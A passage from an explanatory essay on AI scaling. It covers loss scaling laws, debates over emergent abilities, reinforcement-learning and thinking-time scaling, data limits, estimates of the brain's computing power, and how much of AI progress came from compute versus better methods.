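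L = 1.8172 + 482.01 / N^0.3478 + 2085.43 / D^0.3658

### What ten times more compute buys

For Gopher, the corrected formula gives 1.817 + 0.050 + 0.132 = 2.000 (after rounding). The data term is the larger problem, since the network had too little text for its size. For Chinchilla it gives 1.817 + 0.081 + 0.075 = 1.974, with the two terms nearly in balance. We can now increase Chinchilla's compute tenfold at a time and divide each increase equally between weights and tokens:

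| Compute (FLOP) | Weights | Tokens | Size term | Data term | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.9 × 10²³ | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.974 |
| 5.9 × 10²⁴ | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 0.055 | 0.049 | 1.921 |
| 5.9 × 10²⁵ | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.037 | 0.032 | 1.886 |
| 5.9 × 10²⁶ | 2.2 trillion | 44 trillion | 0.025 | 0.021 | 1.863 |

Each step cuts the removable loss, the part above E, by about a third. Halving that part takes about 49 times the compute. Because E is constant, the total loss falls by only 2.7% in the first step and 1.2% in the last.

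E is uncertain. Besiroglu and colleagues give it a standard error of 0.03, about as much as the total loss falls between neighbouring rows. The original fit put E at 1.69. So we know fairly well how fast the loss falls, but not how much further it can fall.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the best-known successful forecast. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI accurately predicted its final loss from networks trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute.

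Such forecasts take skill and can go wrong. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that Hoffmann's formula describes the original runs well but predicts larger ones less and less accurately as the gap in compute grows. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) looked for scaling laws in networks with as few as 4 million weights. They could see no law when they tried only 4 combinations of training settings for each size, but found an accurate one when they tried 256. They warn that even then, extrapolating the loss compounds small errors. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, said in 2024 that scaling laws are empirical observations like Moore's law, not laws of physics.

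### The scaling hypothesis and its three claims

The writer Gwern Branwen gave the scaling hypothesis its best-known form in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, a 2020 essay about GPT-3. In the strong version, once we have a network design that scales, we need only train larger and larger networks, and "ever more sophisticated behavior will emerge naturally" because that is the easiest way to do well on all the data. Gwern attributed a weaker version to DeepMind, in which people still have to find the right algorithm for each part of a mind, but each part then improves with scale. The strong version goes further than Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson", which favours general methods that make use of more computation.

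The strong version combines three claims:

- The error falls predictably with scale.
- Falling error brings new abilities.
- Those abilities eventually amount to general intelligence.

Scaling laws are evidence for the first claim only. Gwern supported the second with an argument about what is left to learn. A network first learns which letters are common, then words, then grammar. The remaining errors are in places where prediction requires knowledge or reasoning, such as whether ice cream in a freezer will melt. These errors are rare, so correcting them hardly changes the average loss. Gwern estimated that always choosing correctly between "he" and "she", rather than guessing, would lower a network's loss by less than 0.02 bits per character. A small fall in loss late in training could therefore represent a large gain in ability.

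This is plausible, but it doesn't let us predict which abilities will come or when. Gwern calculated that a thousand times GPT-3's compute would reduce its loss from 1.73 to 1.24, but wrote "I don't know" about what such a network would be able to do. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's main objection, in a 2024 essay excerpted on the blog New Savanna, was that the laws only describe how well a model predicts the next word, while users care about new abilities, which follow no known law. They saw virtually no chance that scaling alone would lead to general intelligence.

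### Sudden jumps

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, and collected dozens of examples. On a test of short sums and multiplications, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until about 2 × 10²² FLOP of training, and then improved sharply. If abilities appear like this, nobody can forecast them by extrapolating from the scores of smaller models.

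One of their cases, the Word in Context test, bears directly on the understanding argument. In this test, a model has to say whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 did no better than chance. Its developers suspected that the network's design or training task was the cause, and suggested a model that reads in both directions. Google's PaLM later did better than chance without such a redesign, using about eight times as much training compute as GPT-3, so in this case the problem was a lack of scale.

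Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued in 2023 that the jumps come mostly from the way researchers keep score. Suppose an answer has five digits and counts as right only if all five are right. If the model gets each digit right with probability p, and the digits are independent, its score is p⁵:

| Chance of getting one digit right | Chance of getting all five right |
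|---|---|
| 0.50 | 3% |
| 0.70 | 17% |
| 0.90 | 59% |
| 0.98 | 90% |

If a sum is marked correct only when every digit is right, steady progress on single digits looks like a long failure followed by a sudden success. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave GPT-3 models credit for partly correct sums, the jump disappeared. With more test questions, they found that even the small models did slightly better than chance. Over 92% of the emergent abilities claimed for one large collection of tests appeared under two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing.

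This explains many of the jumps, but they still matter. A bank has little use for a sum with four correct digits out of five, so an ability can become useful suddenly even if it developed gradually. Forecasters should therefore track accuracy on individual digits.

Some jumps also remain when the scoring changes. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models on the same text and gave them 12 tests. On eight of the tests, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, two sets of exam questions and two of mathematical word problems, scores stayed at chance level until the loss fell to about 2.2. (This loss is not comparable with the figures in the table above, because the text and tokens are different.) On the exam questions, the probability the models gave to the correct answer,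 a continuous measure, followed the same pattern. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) also reports abrupt changes under several continuous measures. The sudden drop in error when networks learn small parities is another example.

Du and colleagues also found that models with the same loss had about the same abilities, whatever their size. This is the best support for the second claim. Loss is therefore informative about abilities, but researchers have to train a model to a given loss to find out which abilities come with it.

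### Skills that did not improve with size

Many skills do not improve smoothly with scale. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found predictable improvement in only 18. In the others, performance got worse, went up and down, jumped, was too noisy to read or showed no trend. That count may overstate the problem, since the same task could behave differently in another laboratory's experiment. One reading test showed no trend in one set of models because those models' losses were too similar.

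Larger models also do worse on some tasks. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Scaling*, ran a contest with prizes for finding such tasks and selected 11. The trend often reversed at larger sizes. Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, tested models with up to five times the compute of those in the contest, and performance still fell with size on only four of the 11 tasks. GPT-4 reversed the trend on one of the contest's tasks, in which the model must judge whether a bet was wise even though it turned out badly.

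Larger models still do worse than smaller ones on some problems. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) identifies only 115 of 1,485 test problems (7.7%) on which models with at most 10 billion weights beat models with at least 70 billion.

Forecasts of a model's abilities work best when they extrapolate over a small range of compute. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's success at writing short programs from models trained with at most a thousandth of its compute, but left out the 15 hardest problems. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) finds its forecasts useful when the largest model they are based on has at least about a hundredth of the target model's compute. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) makes forecasts with a trained neural network instead of a fixed formula, but notes that predicting task performance reliably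 remains a challenge.

### Reinforcement learning and thinking time

All these curves concern learning to predict text. Since 2024, developers have also put a great deal of compute into reinforcement learning and into letting models work for longer on each question.

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more probable. In 2025 Devvrit Khatri, Lovish Madaan and colleagues spent more than 400,000 hours of graphics-processor time measuring how this scales. Their curve is S-shaped and has a ceiling:

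share of the possible gain achieved = 1 / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

C_mid is the compute that brings half the gain, and B determines how steep the curve is. If B is 1, ten times C_mid brings 91% of the gain and a hundred times brings 99%. A curve fitted to the early part of a run correctly predicted how the run would continue up to 100,000 hours. Some changes to the training recipe raised the ceiling, while others only helped the model approach it sooner. A recipe that leads at a small scale can therefore fall behind at a large one. With a given recipe and starting model, more compute eventually stops helping, and someone has to find a better recipe or start from a better model.

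OpenAI published the best-known curves for thinking time in September 2024 with o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to write out long chains of reasoning. Its accuracy on the AIME, a difficult school mathematics contest, rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the compute used for reinforcement learning and for thinking. With one attempt per problem, o1 solved 74%, compared with 12% for an earlier model, GPT-4o. Taking the most common answer from 64 attempts raised o1's score to 83%, and using a trained scorer to choose among 1,000 attempts raised it to 93%.

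On such a curve, each further gain of the same size requires multiplying the compute. In 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord estimated from OpenAI's charts that reinforcement learning needed about 10,000 times more compute to match the improvement from 100 times more thinking time. Developers could increase reinforcement learning quickly at first because it started as a very small share of the training budget, but they cannot repeat this once it takes up a large share.

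Repeated attempts show the same diminishing returns. In 2024 Bradley Brown, Jordan Juravsky and colleagues had a model try to fix real software faults. It fixed 15.9% of them with one attempt each and 56% with 250. If every fault had been equally hard and each attempt independent, five attempts would have fixed 58%. The actual success rate rises much more slowly because some faults are easy and others are nearly impossible for the model. The 56% also depends on automatic tests that pick out the successful attempt. Without such a check, choosing the most common answer stops helping after a few hundred attempts.

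In 2025 Aryo Pradipta Gema and colleagues constructed tasks on which several models did worse the longer they reasoned. Some of these tasks were simple counting questions with irrelevant numbers added, and some of the models became more distracted by those numbers as they reasoned longer.

### How long the data will last

Under Hoffmann's formula, each step requires more text. In 2024 Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI estimated that people had written about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text and that developers would use all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032. Training at the scale in the last row of the table above would take 44 trillion tokens. Another hundredfold increase in compute would require about 440 trillion, more than the estimated total.

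Developers can train on the same text more than once. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) reports that up to about four passes are almost as good as new text, and that further repetition eventually adds nothing. Four times the data supports roughly sixteen times the compute, so repetition delays the shortage by only a little more than one tenfold increase in compute. Reinforcement learning helps more in mathematics and programming, where a model can produce its own attempts and a program can check them. It is less clear what would replace human text in subjects where no program can check the answers.

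People need far less text than language models do. A child hears perhaps a hundred million words by the age of thirteen, about a ten-thousandth of what Chinchilla was trained on. Part of the difference may come from what children see and do, and from what evolution built into their brains. So Geman and his colleagues' complaint about the number of examples neural networks need still holds in a milder form, although the internet happened to contain enough of them.

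### Which scaling objections remain

The measurements answer the objection that the work grows exponentially, at least for average error on ordinary text. Reducing the removable loss to a tenth takes about 400,000 times the compute, but this growth follows a power law. Faster computers therefore help, and premise 3 of the old argument does not follow from the failures of small networks. The forecasts also worked without an accepted theory of why the loss follows a power law, though Kaplan and colleagues hoped that someone would find one.

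Average loss barely reflects performance on rare tasks. Suppose one token in a million depends on the parity of a secret set of bits. A model that can only guess has an extra loss of 0.69 on that token, which adds 0.0000007 to the average. The scaling law would appear to hold whether or not the model ever learned the task. Every curve described here is therefore compatible with the proofs that gradient descent cannot find large secret parities, and with a model lacking any other ability that hardly helps it predict ordinary text.

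The objection about diminishing returns also remains, and the measurements quantify it. A 0.05 fall in the loss means nothing to a user, though over that fall a model may go from guessing at exam questions to answering them.

None of the graphs plots general intelligence. The third claim of the scaling hypothesis extrapolates from a growing list of abilities, and no formula gives the loss at which the list would be complete. Someone who believes that an idea is missing can accept every scaling law so far and still expect that some abilities will never appear. But the case of Word in Context shows that it is risky to name one of those abilities in advance.

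## How much computing power intelligence needs

Scaling laws show that neural networks keep improving with more compute, but not how much compute a machine would need to match a person. Premise 3 of the old argument is true only if computers reached that amount long ago.

McCarthy gave the plainest statement of the view that the limit is understanding rather than computing power. He thought in 2007 that the computers of thirty years earlier already had plenty of speed and memory, but that programs could do only what their designers understood well enough to program. Papert made a narrower claim in 1988. He said that the new demonstrations of neural networks all ran on small computers and could easily have run in 1970, in reply to the many people who credited powerful parallel computers with the field's revival. He thought supercomputers had helped mainly by capturing the public's imagination.

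### Moravec and McCarthy in 1976

Hans Moravec, a student of McCarthy's at Stanford who worked on robot vision, took the opposite view. In *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence* (1976), he estimated that a typical AI laboratory's computer had about a millionth of a human brain's computing power, and blamed this gap for the field's disappointing progress.

Moravec based one of his estimates on vision. He assumed that the visual system applies about a thousand simple operations, such as sharpening edges, to each of ten images per second. The laboratory's computer, a PDP-10, took 160 seconds to apply one such operation to an image of a million points. This made it 1.6 million times too slow, or about 100,000 times if it did not have to apply every operation to every part of every image.

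Moravec compared AI to flight. Early aircraft designers struggled because engines were too weak for how much they weighed, and they learned to refine wings after they had built poor aeroplanes that flew. "With enough power anything will fly", he wrote. He argued that more powerful computers would let researchers try schemes that were then impractical and improve the ones that worked.

McCarthy's reply, *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), used these figures to argue against Moravec. A thousand operations at 160 seconds each take 160,000 seconds, or less than two days, for one image. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time, and a newer PDP-10 would need only nine hours. If a brute-force solution to vision existed, Moravec could demonstrate it on a single picture. McCarthy doubted that the ideas of the time would produce human-level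 intelligence even with a billion times the processing power.

This is a good reply, because a slow computer with enough memory can run any program that a fast one can. But it assumes that somebody already has the program, whereas Moravec was talking mostly about how people would find it. Nobody knew which thousand operations to apply, and a program that had to learn them from a million pictures would have needed 5,000 years to process each picture once. McCarthy conceded that the shortest path to AI might well include Moravec's million-fold increase.

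### Three meanings of "enough"

In a forum exchange from the 2010s, one participant said that hardware no longer held back general intelligence, since some organisation would gladly spend a billion dollars on a computer to run it if anyone knew how to build it. Another replied that even a correct design, running at human speed on such a computer, would take decades to educate, and that the first design would almost certainly be wrong, so the builders would need to try many.

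Enough computing power can mean enough to run a mind, to train one, or to discover a working method by trial and error. The first is a rate, measured in operations per second (FLOP/s), and the other two are total numbers of operations.

Running a neural network, training it and searching for its design take very different amounts of computation. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, gives the example of ResNet-152, an image classifier. It needs about 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify one image, but training it took about 10¹⁹ FLOP, a billion times as much. If its designers had trained a thousand full-size versions, the total would have been about 10²² FLOP.

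### Running a mind

Moravec's estimates for the brain rose over time. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, gives them as about 10¹² operations per second in the 1970s, 10¹³ in the mid-1980s and 10¹⁴ in the 1990s. The last figure, which Moravec (1998) explains in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, starts from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. The retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times per second, and a robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection:

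100 × 1,000,000 × 10 = 10⁹ instructions per second

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 10¹⁴.

Joseph Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and put most weight on a different method, which *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020) summarises. It counts the signals that pass between neurons. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ connections, each connection carries a signal between once every ten seconds and once per second, and modelling the effect of a signal takes perhaps 1 to 100 operations:

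Low: 10¹⁴ × 0.1 × 1 = 10¹³ FLOP/s

High: 10¹⁵ × 1 × 100 = 10¹⁷ FLOP/s

Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to match the brain, given the right software, and put the chance of needing more than 10²¹ at under 10%. He also pointed out that the retina does much more than Moravec assumed, such as anticipating movement. Neural networks that predict the retina's output use at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure, although they may do far more computation than necessary.

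Moravec's forecasts had mixed success. In 1976 he expected the necessary power to be available within about ten years, but in the late 1980s AI researchers were still using computers that ran about a million instructions per second. Progress in electronics had made those computers cheaper rather than faster. His forecast from the 1980s was more successful. He predicted that a $10,000 computer would reach 10¹³ operations per second by 2020 or 2030, and by 2020 a graphics processor at about that price could do 10¹⁴, at least for the parallel arithmetic that neural networks need.

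Today's hardware is probably fast enough to run a mind. A single chip in a new AI data centre exceeds 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Memory is a tighter limit, because one byte for each of 10¹⁴ connections would fill the memory of about 500 such chips, but the largest data centres have far more chips than that. Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Training v6.1* puts the number in Colossus 2, one of the largest, at 550,000. Together, these chips could reach 10²¹ FLOP/s at top speed.

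The computers of the 1970s, which McCarthy said in 2007 were fast enough, were far slower. By Carlsmith's central estimate, a computer performing a million operations per second would take about thirty years to reproduce one second of thought. No supercomputer reached 10¹⁵ FLOP/s until 2008.

This does not prove McCarthy wrong, because a well-designed program might need far less computation than the brain. Carlsmith compares his method to counting the bricks in an old bridge, which gives a sufficient number but not the minimum. Some abilities seem to need less computation than the brain's figure. The language model Chinchilla, which has 70 billion weights, needs about 1.4 × 10¹¹ operations per token, so it can produce text at the speed of speech with less than 10¹² FLOP/s. The necessary memory may also be smaller than the number of connections suggests. In 1986 the psychologist Thomas Landauer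 estimated, from experiments on learning and forgetting, that people retain about a billion bits (125 megabytes) over a lifetime, little enough to fit on a large disk drive of the 1970s.

McCarthy's view is harder to defend for sight and hearing. In *Ripples and Puddles*, Moravec granted that the idea that computers had sufficient hardware could seem plausible for reasoning, but called it "preposterous for sensing". Eyes and ears deliver megabytes of data per second, while the PDP-10's main memory held 1.2 megabytes. Nobody has shown that a 1970s computer could not reason like a person, given the right program, but it is hard to believe that one could have processed sights and sounds as a person does in real time.

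### Old networks on old computers

We can test the claims about training by working out how long well-known neural networks would have taken on the computers of the 1970s.

NETtalk, which Terrence Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg built in the mid-1980s, learned to pronounce English text. It had 18,629 weights and got about 95% of the sounds in its training text right after 50,000 words, or roughly 250,000 letters. Training takes about six operations per weight for each letter:

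6 × 18,629 × 250,000 = 2.8 × 10¹⁰ FLOP

Sejnowski and Rosenberg reported that a VAX-11/780, a computer introduced in 1977, could train a network of 10,000 weights at about two letters per second. At that speed, which is equivalent to 120,000 FLOP/s, training NETtalk would take less than three days.

TD-Gammon, by Gerald Tesauro of IBM, learned backgammon in the early 1990s by playing against itself. One version lost a series of 40 games against a former world champion by a single point. It had about 16,000 weights, not counting some extra inputs that Tesauro designed by hand, and trained on 1.5 million games. If a game lasts 55 moves and the program has to compare 20 possible positions before each move, it needs about 740,000 operations per move:

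1,500,000 × 55 × 740,000 = 6 × 10¹³ FLOP

AlexNet, by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, won the 2012 contest for classifying ImageNet photographs. Its five best guesses missed the right label for 15% of the photographs, compared with 26% for the runner-up. It trained on 1.2 million photographs, going through them about 90 times. Training took about 4.3 billion operations per photograph on each pass, or nearly 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in total.

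The table also includes the Cray-1, a 1976 supercomputer that cost about $8 million. Its assumed speed on this kind of work is 50 million FLOP/s, about a third of its top speed.

| Network | Training compute (FLOP) | Time on a VAX-11/780 | Time on a Cray-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| XOR network (1986) | 1.2 × 10⁵ | 1 second | under a second |
| NETtalk (1987) | 2.8 × 10¹⁰ | 3 days | 9 minutes |
| TD-Gammon (early 1990s) | 6 × 10¹³ | 16 years | 2 weeks |
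| AlexNet (2012) | 5 × 10¹⁷ | 130,000 years | 300 years |

Papert was right about the networks he was discussing. His own example, the XOR network, takes a second to train. NETtalk would have taken three days on a shared computer, which is not quite "with ease", but a 1970s laboratory could have trained it if someone had thought of it. TD-Gammon is a borderline case, because a 1970s supercomputer could have trained it, but only if the owner had given Tesauro a great deal of time on the machine, especially if the first few attempts had failed.

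Work on computer vision supports Moravec's view. In 2009 Rajat Raina, Anand Madhavan and Andrew Ng used a graphics processor to train networks up to 70 times faster than an ordinary processor could, which cut the time for a network of 100 million weights from several weeks to about a day. In 2010 Dan Cireşan, Jürgen Schmidhuber and colleagues used a graphics processor and plain backpropagation to train large but otherwise ordinary layered networks on handwritten digits, adding slightly distorted copies of the digits to the training data. Their error rate of 0.35% was the lowest yet reported on that test. Scaruffi (2018), in *Intelligence is not Artificial*, a book sceptical of AI, attributes both results to processing power and data, not to any improvement in theory.

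AlexNet is a less clean test, because its designers also used newer training techniques, and ImageNet had not existed a few years earlier. Someone using today's methods could train an equally good network with less compute. But even a network that needed a thousandth of the compute would have taken 130 years to train on a VAX.

Some researchers changed their minds about the importance of computing power after larger systems outperformed theirs. In January 2026, the blog New Savanna quoted a vision researcher who had spent months at Oxford designing networks with carefully chosen inductive biases. In 2021, a simple system trained with far more compute outperformed those networks. The researcher then found that Moravec had already argued for the importance of computing power in 1976.

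### A lifetime of learning

We can roughly estimate the computation needed to train a mind by multiplying the brain's computing rate by the time a person spends learning. Thirty years is about 10⁹ seconds, so at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s the total is about 10²⁴ FLOP.

AI companies rarely publish how much compute they use to train their models, but outsiders can estimate it. Internazionale's *Perché addestrare l'intelligenza artificiale richiede tanti calcoli e tanta energia* (2026) gives 1.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-1 (2018), 2.6 × 10²⁴ for GPT-3.5, 2.1 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4 and nearly 10²⁷ for GPT-6 Astra (2026). A year earlier, the largest known training run was Grok 4's, which Epoch AI estimated at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

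The figure of 10²⁷ FLOP for Astra fits what is known about the hardware. According to Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026), training took 100,000 graphics processors between 90 and 120 days. Each processor would therefore have to average 1.0 to 1.3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. That is about half the top speed of Nvidia's Blackwell chips at 16-bit precision, which is a normal efficiency for training.

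| Estimate for the brain | FLOP/s | Thirty-year total (FLOP) | Lifetimes in a run of 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1970s | 10¹² | 10²¹ | 1,000,000 |
| Moravec, 1980s | 10¹³ | 10²² | 100,000 |
| Moravec, 1990s | 10¹⁴ | 10²³ | 10,000 |
| Carlsmith, central estimate | 10¹⁵ | 10²⁴ | 1,000 |
| Carlsmith, top of the main range | 10¹⁷ | 10²⁶ | 10 |
| Carlsmith, less than 10% chance of needing more | 10²¹ | 10³⁰ | 0.001 |

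By the central estimate, training runs first exceeded the compute of a human lifetime in about 2022, with GPT-3.5. That model was far from general intelligence, so a lifetime's worth of compute was not enough with the methods its developers had. Later models trained with hundreds of times more compute were much more capable. In the 1970s, a lifetime's worth was out of reach by any of these estimates. Even the lowest, 10²¹ FLOP, would have taken a Cray-1 more than 600,000 years.

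McCarthy would probably have regarded the thousand lifetimes in Astra's training as a sign that its designers lacked understanding, because if a brain can learn from so much less, a more efficient method must exist. This is a fair point, but the comparison has problems beyond the uncertainty about the brain. Evolution has already given a newborn brain structure, while a network starts from random weights. Language models also learn far more facts and languages than any one person.

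The inefficiency also matters less than it seems, because developers have to train a model only once. In 1998 Moravec predicted that large computers "at the factory", perhaps a thousand times as powerful as the one inside a robot, would do the training, and that the makers would then copy the results into any number of machines. Training that takes the equivalent of a thousand childhoods can be worthwhile for a company if millions of people then use the model.

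So for training, premise 3 was false when McCarthy and Papert defended it, except for small tasks. Whether it is true now depends on the method. By most of these estimates, current computers are powerful enough to train a learner as efficient as a person, but developers using current methods still benefit from more compute.

### Finding the method by trial

The remaining quantity is the compute needed to discover a method that works. The only known process that produced general intelligence without any understanding is evolution, so its total gives an idea of how much a blind search might take. Ajeya Cotra, who worked with Carlsmith at Open Philanthropy, made a rough estimate in 2020. It assumes that about 10²¹ animals were alive at a time, most of them as simple as tiny worms, with nervous systems that do about 10⁴ operations per second. Over 10¹⁶ seconds, or some 300 million years, this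 gives

10²¹ × 10⁴ × 10¹⁶ = 10⁴¹ FLOP

This is 100 trillion times the compute used to train Astra. *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence* (Satariano, Mozur and colleagues) reports an estimate that the world's data centres hold about 20 million AI chips. If each ran at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s without a break, they would need about 160 billion years to do this much computation.

Nobody can find general intelligence by repeating evolution on a computer, so people have to contribute ideas, and the understanding argument is right to that extent. But 10⁴¹ is a poor guide to how much computing power researchers need. Evolution selected animals for survival, not intelligence, and could change designs only by small random steps. Researchers can borrow ideas from mathematics or the brain, test them on small networks first, and drop those that fail.

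Such tests still take computing power, and this was Moravec's strongest argument. A vision researcher with a PDP-10 could hardly test an idea on a thousand pictures, let alone compare a hundred ideas. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that one data centre could complete more than 20 GPT-4-scale runs each month. The same compute would train AlexNet over 800 million times. AI companies use much of their capacity for such tests. Epoch AI estimates that the final training of released models took only a minority of OpenAI's research compute in 2024.

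The amount of compute needed for discovery depends on how good the guesses are, because better guesses require fewer trials. A researcher with a correct theory might need one experiment, while one with only a vague idea might need thousands. Understanding and computing power can therefore partly replace each other, and AI researchers in the 1970s were short of both.

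## How much of the progress came from compute and how much from ideas

The old argument over whether computing power or understanding is the limit depends on how far each can replace the other. Adding more of one achieves little when the other is the bottleneck. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution.

### What makes an input a bottleneck

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, treat AI research as a process with two inputs. One is the compute used for experiments, C, and the other is research effort, R, the work of people or of AI systems that replace them. If both inputs have equal weight, their formula for the amount of useful research is

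F = (½C^r + ½R^r)^(1/r), where r = 1 − 1/σ

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. If researchers' wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a laboratory that wants the same output as cheaply as possible raises its ratio of compute to researchers by σ%. (When σ is 1, the formula becomes √(C × R).)

Suppose both inputs start at 1, and a laboratory increases its research effort a hundredfold without any more compute. If σ is 0.5, then r is −1 and

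F = 1 / (½ × 1 + ½ × 1/100) = 1 / 0.505 = 1.98

A hundred times the effort only about doubles the output, and no amount of effort could raise it above 2. Other elasticities give very different results:

| Elasticity σ | Output with 10 times the effort | With 100 times | With a million times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 5.3 | 14 | 16 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 1,000 | none |
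| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | 250,000 | none |

A fixed input is a bottleneck if it caps output no matter how much of the other input we add. This happens whenever the elasticity σ is below 1, although the cap can be fairly high (see the second row). If σ is 2, a laboratory that could get no more chips could still make rapid progress by adding researchers.

The formula is symmetrical, so the same table applies when compute grows and research effort stays fixed. If the elasticity was low in 1976, neither Moravec's million-fold increase in computing power nor more research using only a PDP-10 would have achieved much on its own.

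### Dividing up past progress

Past progress is hard to divide between compute and better methods because the two interact. Suppose an old image classifier gets 20% of pictures right. A better method alone raises this to 30%, more compute alone raises it to 40%, and both together raise it to 80%. If we add the compute first, it gets credit for 20 points and the method for 40. If we add the method first, it gets credit for 10 points and the compute for 50. The usual solution, the Shapley value, averages the two orders, which gives 35 points to compute and 25 to the method. But 30 of the 60 points come only from the combination, and splitting those equally is a convention.

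Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, applied this approach to more than a hundred ImageNet classifiers. They fitted a formula that predicts accuracy from compute, the number of training images and the year, using the year as a proxy for better methods. Methods account for 65% of the improvement from AlexNet to the later ResNet-50, and compute for 35%. From AlexNet to a large vision transformer, methods and compute each account for about 44%, and data for the rest. The compute needed for a given accuracy halved about every nine months, with an uncertainty range of 4 to 25 months.

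Compute accounts for more of the progress in language models than ideas do. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) added the year to Hoffmann's formula and fitted it to 231 models from 2012 to 2023. They found that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months. Over nine years, better methods reduced the compute needed by a factor of 22,000, while the compute that developers used grew about a million-fold. Their Shapley analysis attributes 60–95% of the improvement to compute. The share due to methods shrank over time, from about 41% of the improvement between two recurrent networks from 2012 and 2016 to about 7% between an early transformer from 2018 and GPT-3.

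These rates are very uncertain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* compares published estimates, whose margins of error range from 1.1 times less compute needed each year to 300 times less. The formula used by Ho and colleagues assumes that all laboratories have equally good methods at any one time. Parker Whitfill has argued that correcting this could make the estimated rate of progress as much as nine times slower. No model in the data achieved a 22,000-fold saving.

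### Gains that appear only at large scale

If methods really became 22,000 times more efficient, it should be possible to find the changes responsible. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for them by removing modern components from a small transformer and measuring how much more compute it then needed to reach the same loss. Most components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. They also tested the switch to transformers from LSTMs, the recurrent networks that were standard before. Together, all the changes they tested reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the individual reductions would have given 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap.

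They then repeated the comparison at several sizes and found that the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with compute. If this trend is extrapolated to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, switching to transformers cuts the compute needed by a factor of 352. Balancing weights and training data as Hoffmann and colleagues recommended cuts it by a further factor of 3.7, and all the other changes together by 2.6. Multiplied together, these give a total reduction of about 3,360 times, and the first two changes account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total reduction could be as little as a factor of 20.

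The exact numbers are doubtful. The largest network in these experiments had 29 million weights, and Epoch AI points out that the extrapolation covers about five powers of ten, so a small error in the slope would change the factor of 352 considerably. But the general pattern is plausible, and there is older evidence for it. In 2022 Andrej Karpathy took a network from 1989 that read handwritten digits and retrained it with modern techniques. Its error fell by 60% without any more compute or data, but a vision transformer reduced to the same compute performed poorly. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) agrees that the transformer's benefits depend on compute, but attributes a large portion of the gains to changes that help at every size, such as layer normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside a network in a manageable range.

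When the benefit of an idea grows with scale, it is hard to separate the contribution of ideas from that of compute. Suppose a laboratory adopts the transformer and then changes only the amount of compute it uses. Its models' advantage over LSTMs trained with the same compute grows every year, so its methods seem to be improving, although nobody there has had a new idea. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that a series of modern transformers trained with more and more compute improves by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, and not at all relative to plain transformers. This gain depends on both the spending on chips and the transformer, since the same spending would have achieved much less with LSTMs.

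The answer also depends on whether we ask how the best models improved or how much less compute a given ability came to need. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) studies 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It relates each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, to its training compute, release period and developer. Compute explains 80–90% of the performance of the best models. But better methods cut the compute that major developers needed to reach a fixed, modest score by a factor of 50. Two models from the same company could differ in efficiency by a factor of more than 40.

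The figure for the best models may be too high. It relies on an estimate that the compute used to train them rose nearly 5,000-fold from Llama 2 to GPT-4.5. Llama 2 took about 8 × 10²³ FLOP, so GPT-4.5 would have needed about 4 × 10²⁷. That is roughly four times the estimate for GPT-6 Astra, a much later model.

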